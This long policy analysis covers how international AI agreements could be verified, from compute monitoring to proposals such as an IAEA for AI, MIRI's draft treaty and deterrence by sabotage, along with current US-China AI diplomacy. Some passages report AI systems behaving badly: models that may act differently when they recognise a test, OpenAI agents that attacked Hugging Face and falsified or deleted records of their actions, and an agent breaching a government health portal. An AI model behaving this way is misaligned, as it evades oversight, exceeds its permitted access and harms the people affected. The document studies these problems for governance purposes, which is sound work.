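Experiments from 2026 did include disguised training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) summarises two in which software recognised training with 97 and 98 percent accuracy. Detection fell below 50 percent in both when the training was disguised in some ways the software hadn't seen before, although an extra test restored detection in one experiment.

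Kimpson tried the opposite approach, recording permitted work and flagging anything that didn't resemble it. He clamped a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That result is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate a centre with 20,000 chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly ran some training during the recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training, and inspectors would have no sign of trouble. Kimpson's model was thousands of times smaller than one with a trillion weights, and nobody appears to have published a trial in a working data centre.

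Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs physically difficult instead. Inspectors could allow fast links within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow links out of it. Each group could still run a model that answers questions in text, but groups couldn't exchange results fast enough to train a large model efficiently. However, the owner couldn't use those chips for permitted large runs either.

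The sample rule allows smaller runs without notice, so inspectors also need to add up how much computing each job used. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, which is 40 percent of what the 20,000-chip centre can supply in a year. If inspectors could account for a little over 60 percent of the centre's time, they would know that it hadn't completed a prohibited run that year. In a country with a million such chips, the same run would take only 0.8 percent of the year's chip-hours. An ordinary measurement error could hide it, just as measurement error at a large plutonium plant can hide several bombs' worth. AI inspectors do have one advantage, because spare minutes on a million scattered chips would be much harder to combine into one training run than stolen grams of plutonium are to pool.

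A developer could also stop a run just below the limit, save the model and resume training under another name. The records therefore have to show which model each job started from.

Inspectors can test those records by repeating some of the training. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data. Inspectors choose an interval at random, rerun the training from the copy saved at its start, and check whether the result very closely matches the copy saved at its end. If the records were false for a tenth of the intervals, 30 random checks would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

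This check takes a lot of computing. Repeating 30 of the 1,000 stretches in a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 1,000 chips for nearly three months. With 10,000 shorter stretches, repeating 30 would take about nine days, but the developer would have to store 10,000 copies of the model, or 20,000 terabytes if each copy takes up 2 terabytes. A developer might also forge a series of copies that passes the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved problems.

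The last step is to look for undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. In the example, 10,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations in 289 days, so a site that satellites might miss could break the rule in less than ten months.

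Sales records help identify who owns AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips. Epoch relied heavily on public information, so governments with access to manufacturers' records and intelligence should be able to do better.

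People who work on AI models may also reveal violations. OpenAI listed 287 people as contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. An agreement could let such employees meet inspectors privately and regularly, and reward them for reporting violations. A government could reduce the risk of disclosure by using a small, loyal team, which will get easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

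### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues group the methods into six layers, each meant to provide largely independent evidence: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The last three rely on people and need little preparation. It will probably be possible to evade the first three, which are technical, until researchers solve a long list of problems.

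Ansari rates 20 hardware methods from already deployable to only an idea. The methods a treaty needs most, such as counters built into chips, tend to be the least developed. The table combines some of these ratings with assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could catch | Readiness | Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips missing from a declared site | Ready if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
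| Whistleblowers and interviews | Violations that staff know about | Nearly ready, but reliability unclear | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including hidden sites | In use for other treaties, but reliability unclear | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Cloud companies' billing records | Heavy use of rented chips | In use, but misses chips that companies run for themselves | Ansari, 2026 |
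| Software that recognises training | Undeclared training at a known site | Usable with cooperative operators; needs more engineering to catch cheats | Ansari, 2026 |
| Repeating sampled work | False records | Needs computers that both sides trust and better tests for forgeries | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
| Taps on data between chips | Work that doesn't match the records | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Baker and colleagues, 2025 |
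| Sealed processor attached to each chip | Work that doesn't match the records | One version could take under two years to design and test, before fitting it to existing chips | Scher and Thiergart, 2024 |
| Counters built into chips | Computing above a licensed amount | No working prototype; 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread widely | Ansari, 2026 |

Work on the taps has begun, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, gives a more hopeful overall timetable, concluding that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware.

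On the shortest estimate, counters built into chips would take five and a half years to become widespread. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall about 420-fold in that time, so the agreement would need counters in far more computers than its designers had planned for.

Ansari offers one way to make the engineering easier. Tampering has to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, but the hardware doesn't have to make it impossible. The IAEA's seals work the same way.

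### Answering questions without revealing secrets

Under managed access, a chemical company can cover its equipment while inspectors test for a listed substance. Inspectors at an AI company could work under similar limits, for example by reading a summary of a computing job but not its code. Such limits work less well for AI, because inspectors may need to test the model, its code and its training data, which are often the company's most valuable secrets.

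One solution is a sealed computer room that both sides control. The inspectors supply the computers and make sure nobody tampers with them. The developer guards the room and checks everything that leaves it. The inspectors' tests run on the developer's model inside the room, and only the results come out. A thousand yes-or-no answers amount to 125 bytes, while a large model can take up 2 trillion bytes, so nobody could smuggle the model out in the answers. A few bytes could still give away a password, so the developer would also want to know what questions the inspectors are asking.

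A security feature called confidential computing is meant to do the same job inside a chip. The two sides agree on a program in advance and supply their data in encrypted form. The chip decrypts the data only for that program, runs it, and signs the result to prove which program produced it. This is much cheaper than building a guarded room, but both sides have to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 flaws found during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Under an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would also have to trust chips designed by the other's companies.

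Separate devices are easier to trust because they can be simple. Both governments could approve one design for a current sensor, install identical copies, and take apart a few chosen at random to look for hidden transmitters. But these devices provide cruder information. Cryptographers also hope developers will be able to prove mathematically how they trained a model without revealing the model, but Ansari counts such proofs among the least mature methods.

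None of this hides where the data centres are. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study with the same lead author as the six-layer report, suggests that governments could accept that. Nearly all countries have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy sites are, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they based their nuclear weapons. This precedent has looked weaker since June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that Iran had declared. A government that expects to be attacked might not want to disclose where its data centres are.

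### The rules that are hardest to check

The sample rule suits inspectors because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Research often needs far fewer chips than any reasonable threshold would cover, because a team can try out a new training method on small models. The method itself may be a page of code or an idea in a researcher's head.

A ban on certain AI research would also depend on the purpose of the work, as the ban on biological weapons does. The same experiment could make a model both safer and more capable, so two honest reviewers could disagree about whether it was safety or capabilities research. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on interviews, whistleblowers and reviews of code.

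Limits on how people use a model are hard to check because somebody with a copied model can run it on a few chips. Baker and colleagues leave such use out of their main analysis, though they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even when run at a small scale. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside a closely watched data centre, so that inspectors can monitor everything the model does. That could work for a new model, but not for one whose weights the developer has already published.

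Many people in the industry now want rules that are harder to check. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. IFP wants the government to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such limits. Inspectors could look for the jobs that use the most computing power, which are the most visible part of this research, but they would probably miss a small experiment with an important result.

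### Why testing a model is different from weighing plutonium

Governments might also agree that nobody may release a model until it has passed a safety test. Inspectors would first have to check that the developer submitted the right model. They could do this by comparing fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

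Interpreting the result is much harder. Two laboratories that weigh the same plutonium should agree to within a known error, but two teams that test the same model may get very different results, because its performance depends on how they word the questions, which tools it can use, how long it can work and whether they retrain it first. If the model fails to do something dangerous, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right method. A test can therefore give much stronger evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one.

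A short test could also easily miss rare behaviour. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. The models mostly chose peaceful actions, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found similar risks. A model that behaves well in 100 independent trials could still misbehave in as many as 3 percent of similar cases, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a popular model handles many millions of cases.

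Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models a mix of material from tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one, but if it did, a good result would show only how it acts when it thinks somebody is checking.

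A treaty could still require developers to run agreed tests and report the results, and inspectors could verify that they had. The tests would help spot dangerous abilities early. But passing them is much weaker evidence of safety than a correct plutonium balance is evidence of honest accounting, so a treaty shouldn't treat the two alike.

### Whether access can make up for missing technology

The optimists' best argument is that governments don't need most of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware, and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. According to the commentary, giving inspectors access would be fairly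 simple because most AI companies already keep detailed logs.

Inspectors with that much access would probably find an unannounced training run of 10^26 FLOP at a company they were inspecting. They could also check compliance with some limits on research that no sensor could monitor. The logs would need protection from tampering, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found ways to falsify or delete records of their actions.

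Inspecting whole labs would expose their secrets. The AI Frontiers commentary compares the inspectors it proposes to the Americans and Russians who counted warheads at each other's bases, but those inspectors saw warheads under covers that hid their design. Whole-lab inspectors would see the equivalent of the blueprints. The commentary argues that AI secrets leak anyway, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. That is partly true, but inspectors would have a legal right to nearly all of a lab's secrets, whereas spies get them piecemeal and at some risk.

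Koopmanschap and Barten's doubts are mainly about finding chips that somebody has already hidden. They expect inspectors to be able to control known sites, by switching them off if necessary, and to track new chips, because so few factories make them. If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden stock would stop growing, but better algorithms would keep making it more useful. The hidden site with 10,000 chips needs 289 days to match a 10^26 run today. If the compute required fell threefold each year, then three years from now the site could reach the same ability in about 11 days.

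The optimists are probably right about large companies in the next few years, but the sceptics are right about a determined government over a longer period. Scher and Thiergart are closer to the optimists. They think that, given strong political will, countries could verify compliance with many AI agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, although most of the methods they describe still need years of work.

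Baker's study of nuclear arms control supports starting with an incomplete verification system. He reviewed agreements on the spread of nuclear weapons, the superpowers' arsenals and nuclear tests. For each type of agreement, the strongest form of verification had no known major failure, though some violations may have gone undetected. All the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the IAEA began with research reactors before it inspected every nuclear facility in a country. Baker recommends giving an early verification system for AI powers that it can expand quickly.

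An agreement on AI would have to include those powers from the start. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, governments took six years to agree on the Additional Protocol. If the compute needed for a given AI ability fell threefold each year, it would fall more than 700-fold in six years.

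## Proposed international institutions and bargains for AI

Inspectors who know how to find a hidden training run still need a legal right to enter the building, and governments will grant it only if they get something in return. Researchers have proposed several institutions and treaties on this basis, along with one plan that needs no treaty. The proposals differ most in what they offer a government that would rather not take part.

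### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested a body similar to the IAEA to oversee the most powerful AI. Hatz finds that researchers have often discussed this model. Most versions would set safety standards, inspect developers and spread the benefits of AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) adds an emergency role. The IAEA runs a centre that passes on warnings during a nuclear accident and lets countries ask for help. An AI agency could do the same and also check that developers have emergency plans.

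Members of the proposed international AI institution would get help with safe uses of AI, much as the IAEA helps its members with nuclear energy. This offer would appeal most to countries with little AI of their own. The United States and China already have leading models, so they would join mainly to restrain each other.

The agency would also need a way of making decisions. Five case studies by Wasil and colleagues describe how older institutions divide power. The IAEA's board has 35 seats. Thirteen go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and IAEA members elect countries to the other 22 for two-year terms. OPCW members fill all 41 seats on its council by election. The New START commission and the Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, required consensus.

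In an AI institution, reserved seats would give the United States and China the influence they would expect, and majority voting would stop either from blocking a finding against itself. The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 even though Russia and China voted against doing so.

The best argument for an inspectorate is that it gives governments facts from a source other than their own intelligence agencies. The usual objection is that establishing the facts doesn't enforce an agreement. Wasil illustrates this with the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, even though IAEA inspectors had found that Iran was complying. Iran kept to the limits for a while, then began to exceed them.

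Wasil replies that an AI agreement would only have to last until researchers had learned to build and control very capable systems, and he expects compliance to rise and fall in the meantime. That is a fair reply, but the Iran deal had been in effect for only about two years when the United States, its most powerful party, left.

An inspectorate also needs a rule to enforce, and governments haven't agreed on one for AI. The IAEA opened 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and an AI agency could similarly open before governments agree on limits, starting with emergencies and voluntary testing. Its role would be modest at first, but it would have trained staff and working procedures if governments later agreed on limits.

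### A treaty modelled on the NPT

Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, propose an "NPT+" in which a few countries would keep the most advanced AI and the rest would forgo it in return for a share of the benefits. All countries would accept rules on how to use the technology.

Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) proposes a bargain that the United States and its allies could start on their own. He named it after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and coordinating to deny chips and other essential inputs to countries that stay out.

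Under this proposal, a country with no chip industry that joins can buy chips and use the members' AI services, but it has to regulate any frontier developer on its territory. If it refuses to join, it loses access to the chips. The members' companies make nearly all the advanced chips, so the members can provide these benefits and impose the penalty themselves, and no Security Council veto could stop them. This makes the penalty easier to apply than that of any other proposal.

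The main objection is that the arrangement would look like a cartel. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as many countries already complain the nuclear regime does.

The first commitment in O'Keefe's plan answers this by binding the leading countries too. Unlike the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, which promised only to negotiate, members of this club would have to restrict their own companies from the start. So far, however, the United States has adopted the denial of chips without the other two commitments as a package, so countries that have seen only this penalty have little reason to trust what the plan promises.

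Access to chips may also be worth less to China than it was. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because it was trying to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also thought China was "probably many years behind". If he is right on both points, Beijing would lose something by staying out of the club, but would expect to need it less each year.

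### One international project

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revive the joint ownership proposed in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report. An international organisation would have a monopoly on the most dangerous AI development, and governments would close competing projects or hand them over. In exchange, each government would get a say in running the project and a share of what it produced.

Others have suggested similar institutions. Ian Hogarth, the chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, described an "Island", a highly secure joint laboratory that would be the only place where anyone could research superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory.

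A monopoly would remove the race instead of slowing it, because a single project could be cautious without losing to a rival. Stafford and colleagues modelled competition in AI and found that it is especially dangerous when competitors are closely matched. They also found that spending money on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.

A joint project would also make inspection simpler. Under the 1946 plan, any nationally controlled uranium enrichment plant would have been a violation in itself, so inspectors wouldn't have had to determine its purpose. Similarly, any very large training run outside the joint project would break the rules whatever its stated purpose, though inspectors would still have to find it.

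Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the plan would require states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Companies would also have to give up their most valuable work, whereas in 1946 the American government owned its bomb plants and could offer to transfer them. Whoever controlled the joint project would have enormous power, and the project would have no competitor to expose its mistakes.

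Supporters can reply that governments sometimes consider ideas they would normally dismiss. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in Hatz's review, found that leading officials seriously discussed giving up the American nuclear monopoly between 1944 and 1951. A crisis involving AI might prompt similar discussions. But the earlier discussions ended without an agreement, and supporters would still have to explain who would run the project. A joint laboratory for safety research, with no monopoly, would be a more realistic start.

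### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they could do it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries under the treaty. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, at a registered and monitored site.

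These limits are very strict. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 20 times the ceiling, so the treaty would ban new training runs much smaller than one OpenAI had completed by 2023. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 16 chips do 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would need 18 days to do 10^22 operations and about five years to do 10^24, so a group small enough to escape registration could hardly exceed the main limit.

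Like any limit on compute, the ceiling would become less effective as algorithms improved. The draft treaty therefore also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make compliance harder to verify, though inspectors would struggle to detect violations of that ban.

Members could respond to a dangerous project with trade restrictions at first and eventually with sabotage or a military attack, even if the country responsible had never joined.

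In return, governments would keep the AI they already have and would no longer fear a rival building something uncontrollable. MIRI's case depends on the belief that such a system would destroy its makers along with everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, *G* is the value of the weapon to a state that cheats. A government that shared MIRI's belief would assign *G* a negative value and have no reason to cheat, even if nobody was watching.

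Most governments don't share that belief. A government that thought it could control superintelligence would see *G* as enormous, and would want to cheat for the same reason that MIRI wants a treaty. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and offers the draft so that a text is ready if opinion changes.

In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

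The draft is probably the most complete answer to the danger MIRI describes, but also the hardest to adopt in part. A government that doubts the danger could still agree to report large training runs, but it would have little reason to accept a ceiling on training below the level of the models its companies already sell.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, applies the idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. In that nuclear stand-off, neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under the paper's version, "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a government wouldn't try to gain dominance through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project.

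A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The proposal combines this threat with measures to make the United States more competitive and to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

The greatest attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it requires no treaty, inspectors or trust. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed it, argues that something like MAIM already exists, because large data centres are easy to damage and powerful states would not let a rival take control of the world.

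Critics doubt that a rival would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold argues that progress towards superintelligence is hard to observe, because the decisive advance might be an algorithm rather than a new building. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that the threshold for an attack is unclear. Under nuclear deterrence, states respond to missiles in flight, but an AI project becomes more capable gradually, and the last safe moment to stop it may pass unrecognised.

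Uncertainty of this kind could cause attacks as well as prevent them. Suppose a government thinks that letting a rival succeed would be ten times as bad as the consequences of bombing its data centre. It should then attack if it puts the chance of success at more than 10 percent. Suppose also that 1 project in 100 is really about to succeed, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 90 percent of those projects and 5 percent of the others. The chance that an alarm is correct is:

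(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15 percent

The government would attack after every alarm, and about 85 percent of its attacks would hit harmless projects. The numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever the feared outcome is rare and much worse than an attack.

Sabotage under MAIM could also escalate. Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND stress that it is a preventive attack, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after the other side has struck. The victim may feel entitled to hit back, and may not limit its response to data centres. Baum and colleagues, in another work that Hatz reviews, suggest that threats of retaliation could protect vital AI infrastructure and let rival AI powers coexist. This is almost the reverse of MAIM, because the more a country's rivals fear retaliation for attacking its data centres, the less credible their threats of sabotage become.

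Defenders of MAIM reply that deterrence doesn't need perfect information. A government can't be sure of hiding a project that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and even a moderate chance of losing it might make a deal more attractive. Rivals could also clarify the threshold by talking. These points are reasonable, but talks on thresholds, with some way of checking that they are respected, would be the start of a treaty. Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor also suggests that sabotage can spur the effort it was meant to stop. MAIM is more convincing as a description of what governments might do without an agreement than as a substitute for one.

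### What Hatz's review found

All these proposals borrow from nuclear history. Hatz reviewed 43 works that do this explicitly and sorted them by the problem they address: how societies first respond to a transformative technology, how rival states manage its security risks, what international institutions and agreements might look like, and how a country can regulate safety at home.

Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ a lot. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, that help researchers say exactly how AI competition differs from the Cold War. It also offers warnings about what won't work and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss, since officials once took equally ambitious ones seriously.

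Toby Ord draws a warning about secrecy from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Soviet spies got through its security, and Ord concludes that an AI project with equally tight security would also lose its main ideas, so its rivals would stay close behind. A developer who plans to reach powerful AI first and then pause for safety work would therefore have very little time to do it. This argument depends much more on how well people keep secrets under pressure than on any likeness between uranium and software.

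Hatz's finding is persuasive, but her review has three limitations. She included only works that use a nuclear case to draw lessons for AI, so her sample leaves out researchers who found the comparison useless and wrote about something else. She also included only publications in English, although nearly every proposal depends on China. Finally, the review describes how researchers use the comparison, so it is not evidence that the resulting policies would work.

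### The case for smaller steps

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that any of the large proposals will be adopted. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses little else, but AI has uses throughout the economy, so limits on it could affect hospitals and banks as well as armies. Private companies also build AI and make money from it. Hatz reports that researchers widely agree, for much the same reasons, that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race.

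There is also no agreement on how dangerous AI is. In a November 2026 essay, Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence vastly smarter than they are. The same month, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he said it needed careful watching. Governments can sign a treaty while disagreeing about how likely a disaster is, but they do need to agree that there is something to prevent.

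Some researchers in Hatz's review therefore put more faith in norms, openness and contacts between experts. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. He found that simple safety measures are easier to share than complex ones, which require engineers to work closely together. That takes trust, because each side may reveal secrets. A checklist for reporting AI accidents would probably be easy to share, but methods for testing a frontier model might not be, since a good test can reveal what the model can do.

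Stafford and colleagues' result suggests that better safety methods could lead two close rivals to release more powerful systems sooner. That isn't a good reason to withhold a method that prevents accidents, but it means technical exchange can't replace limits if the race itself is the danger.

Under domestic law, nuclear regulators can require an operator to show in advance that its plant keeps certain risks below a set level, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that the plant is dangerous. Researchers have proposed the same rule for AI developers. Other proposals would make developers insure against disasters, as nuclear operators often must, and report accidents and near misses.

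A national law doesn't bind foreign companies, and a government may weaken it if it fears falling behind. But international rules will still need such laws. For example, a government can't warn other governments about an accident that its companies haven't reported to it.

### What governments have set up so far

The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members assess existing research but do not recommend policies, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. The panel published its first report that July. Regular reports could slowly narrow disagreement about AI's dangers, but the panel depends on what developers choose to reveal.

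The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

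The United States and China used different terms for AI in their texts, both of which are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese text refers to AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. The two countries can talk without agreeing on a term, but a treaty would have to define what it covered.

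The incident channel could do for AI what the Moscow hotline did in 1967. But according to the Greek news site InfoCom, the White House didn't say when it would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would share.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that the two governments could use the channel when an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Australia has already reported one such case, in which an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo says both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff to the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm,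 such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

A low threshold for calling would produce many calls and reveal companies' failures to a rival, while a high one might delay the first call until the damage had spread. Governments could reduce the problem by listing a few clear cases that require a call, including any incident that touches nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both leaders should learn of such an incident quickly.

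Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round would be on 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that round.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but much less definite. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide what counts as a major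 military decision.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards on AI but had not defined them, according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi publicly called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Both presidents have therefore accepted in principle that AI poses risks that should be prevented.

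Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor might still find a problem that the company had missed, though a foreign government would have little reason to rely on the result, since it has no part in the audit.

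| Function | UN scientific panel | US-China dialogue | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessment | Reviews research on non-military AI | Governments exchange views on risks | Auditors look at individual companies |
| Communication | Public reports | Talks, and an incident channel with no opening date | None between governments |
| Standards | None | Possible exchange of testing practice | Voluntary company controls |
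| Inspection | None | None | Outside audits, with no role for other states |
| Enforcement | None | None | None |

Some national and regional laws, such as the EU's AI Act, have penalties, but no institution checks one country's claims about frontier AI on behalf of another, and none can punish a country for breaking a promise. No one has yet offered a government anything that would persuade it to accept inspectors.

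Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, thinks relations between Washington and Beijing may not allow much more than the September results. He may be right about limits on AI development, but a written list of incidents that require a call would commit each side to much less. Trump and Xi could agree on one when they meet in Miami in mid-December.
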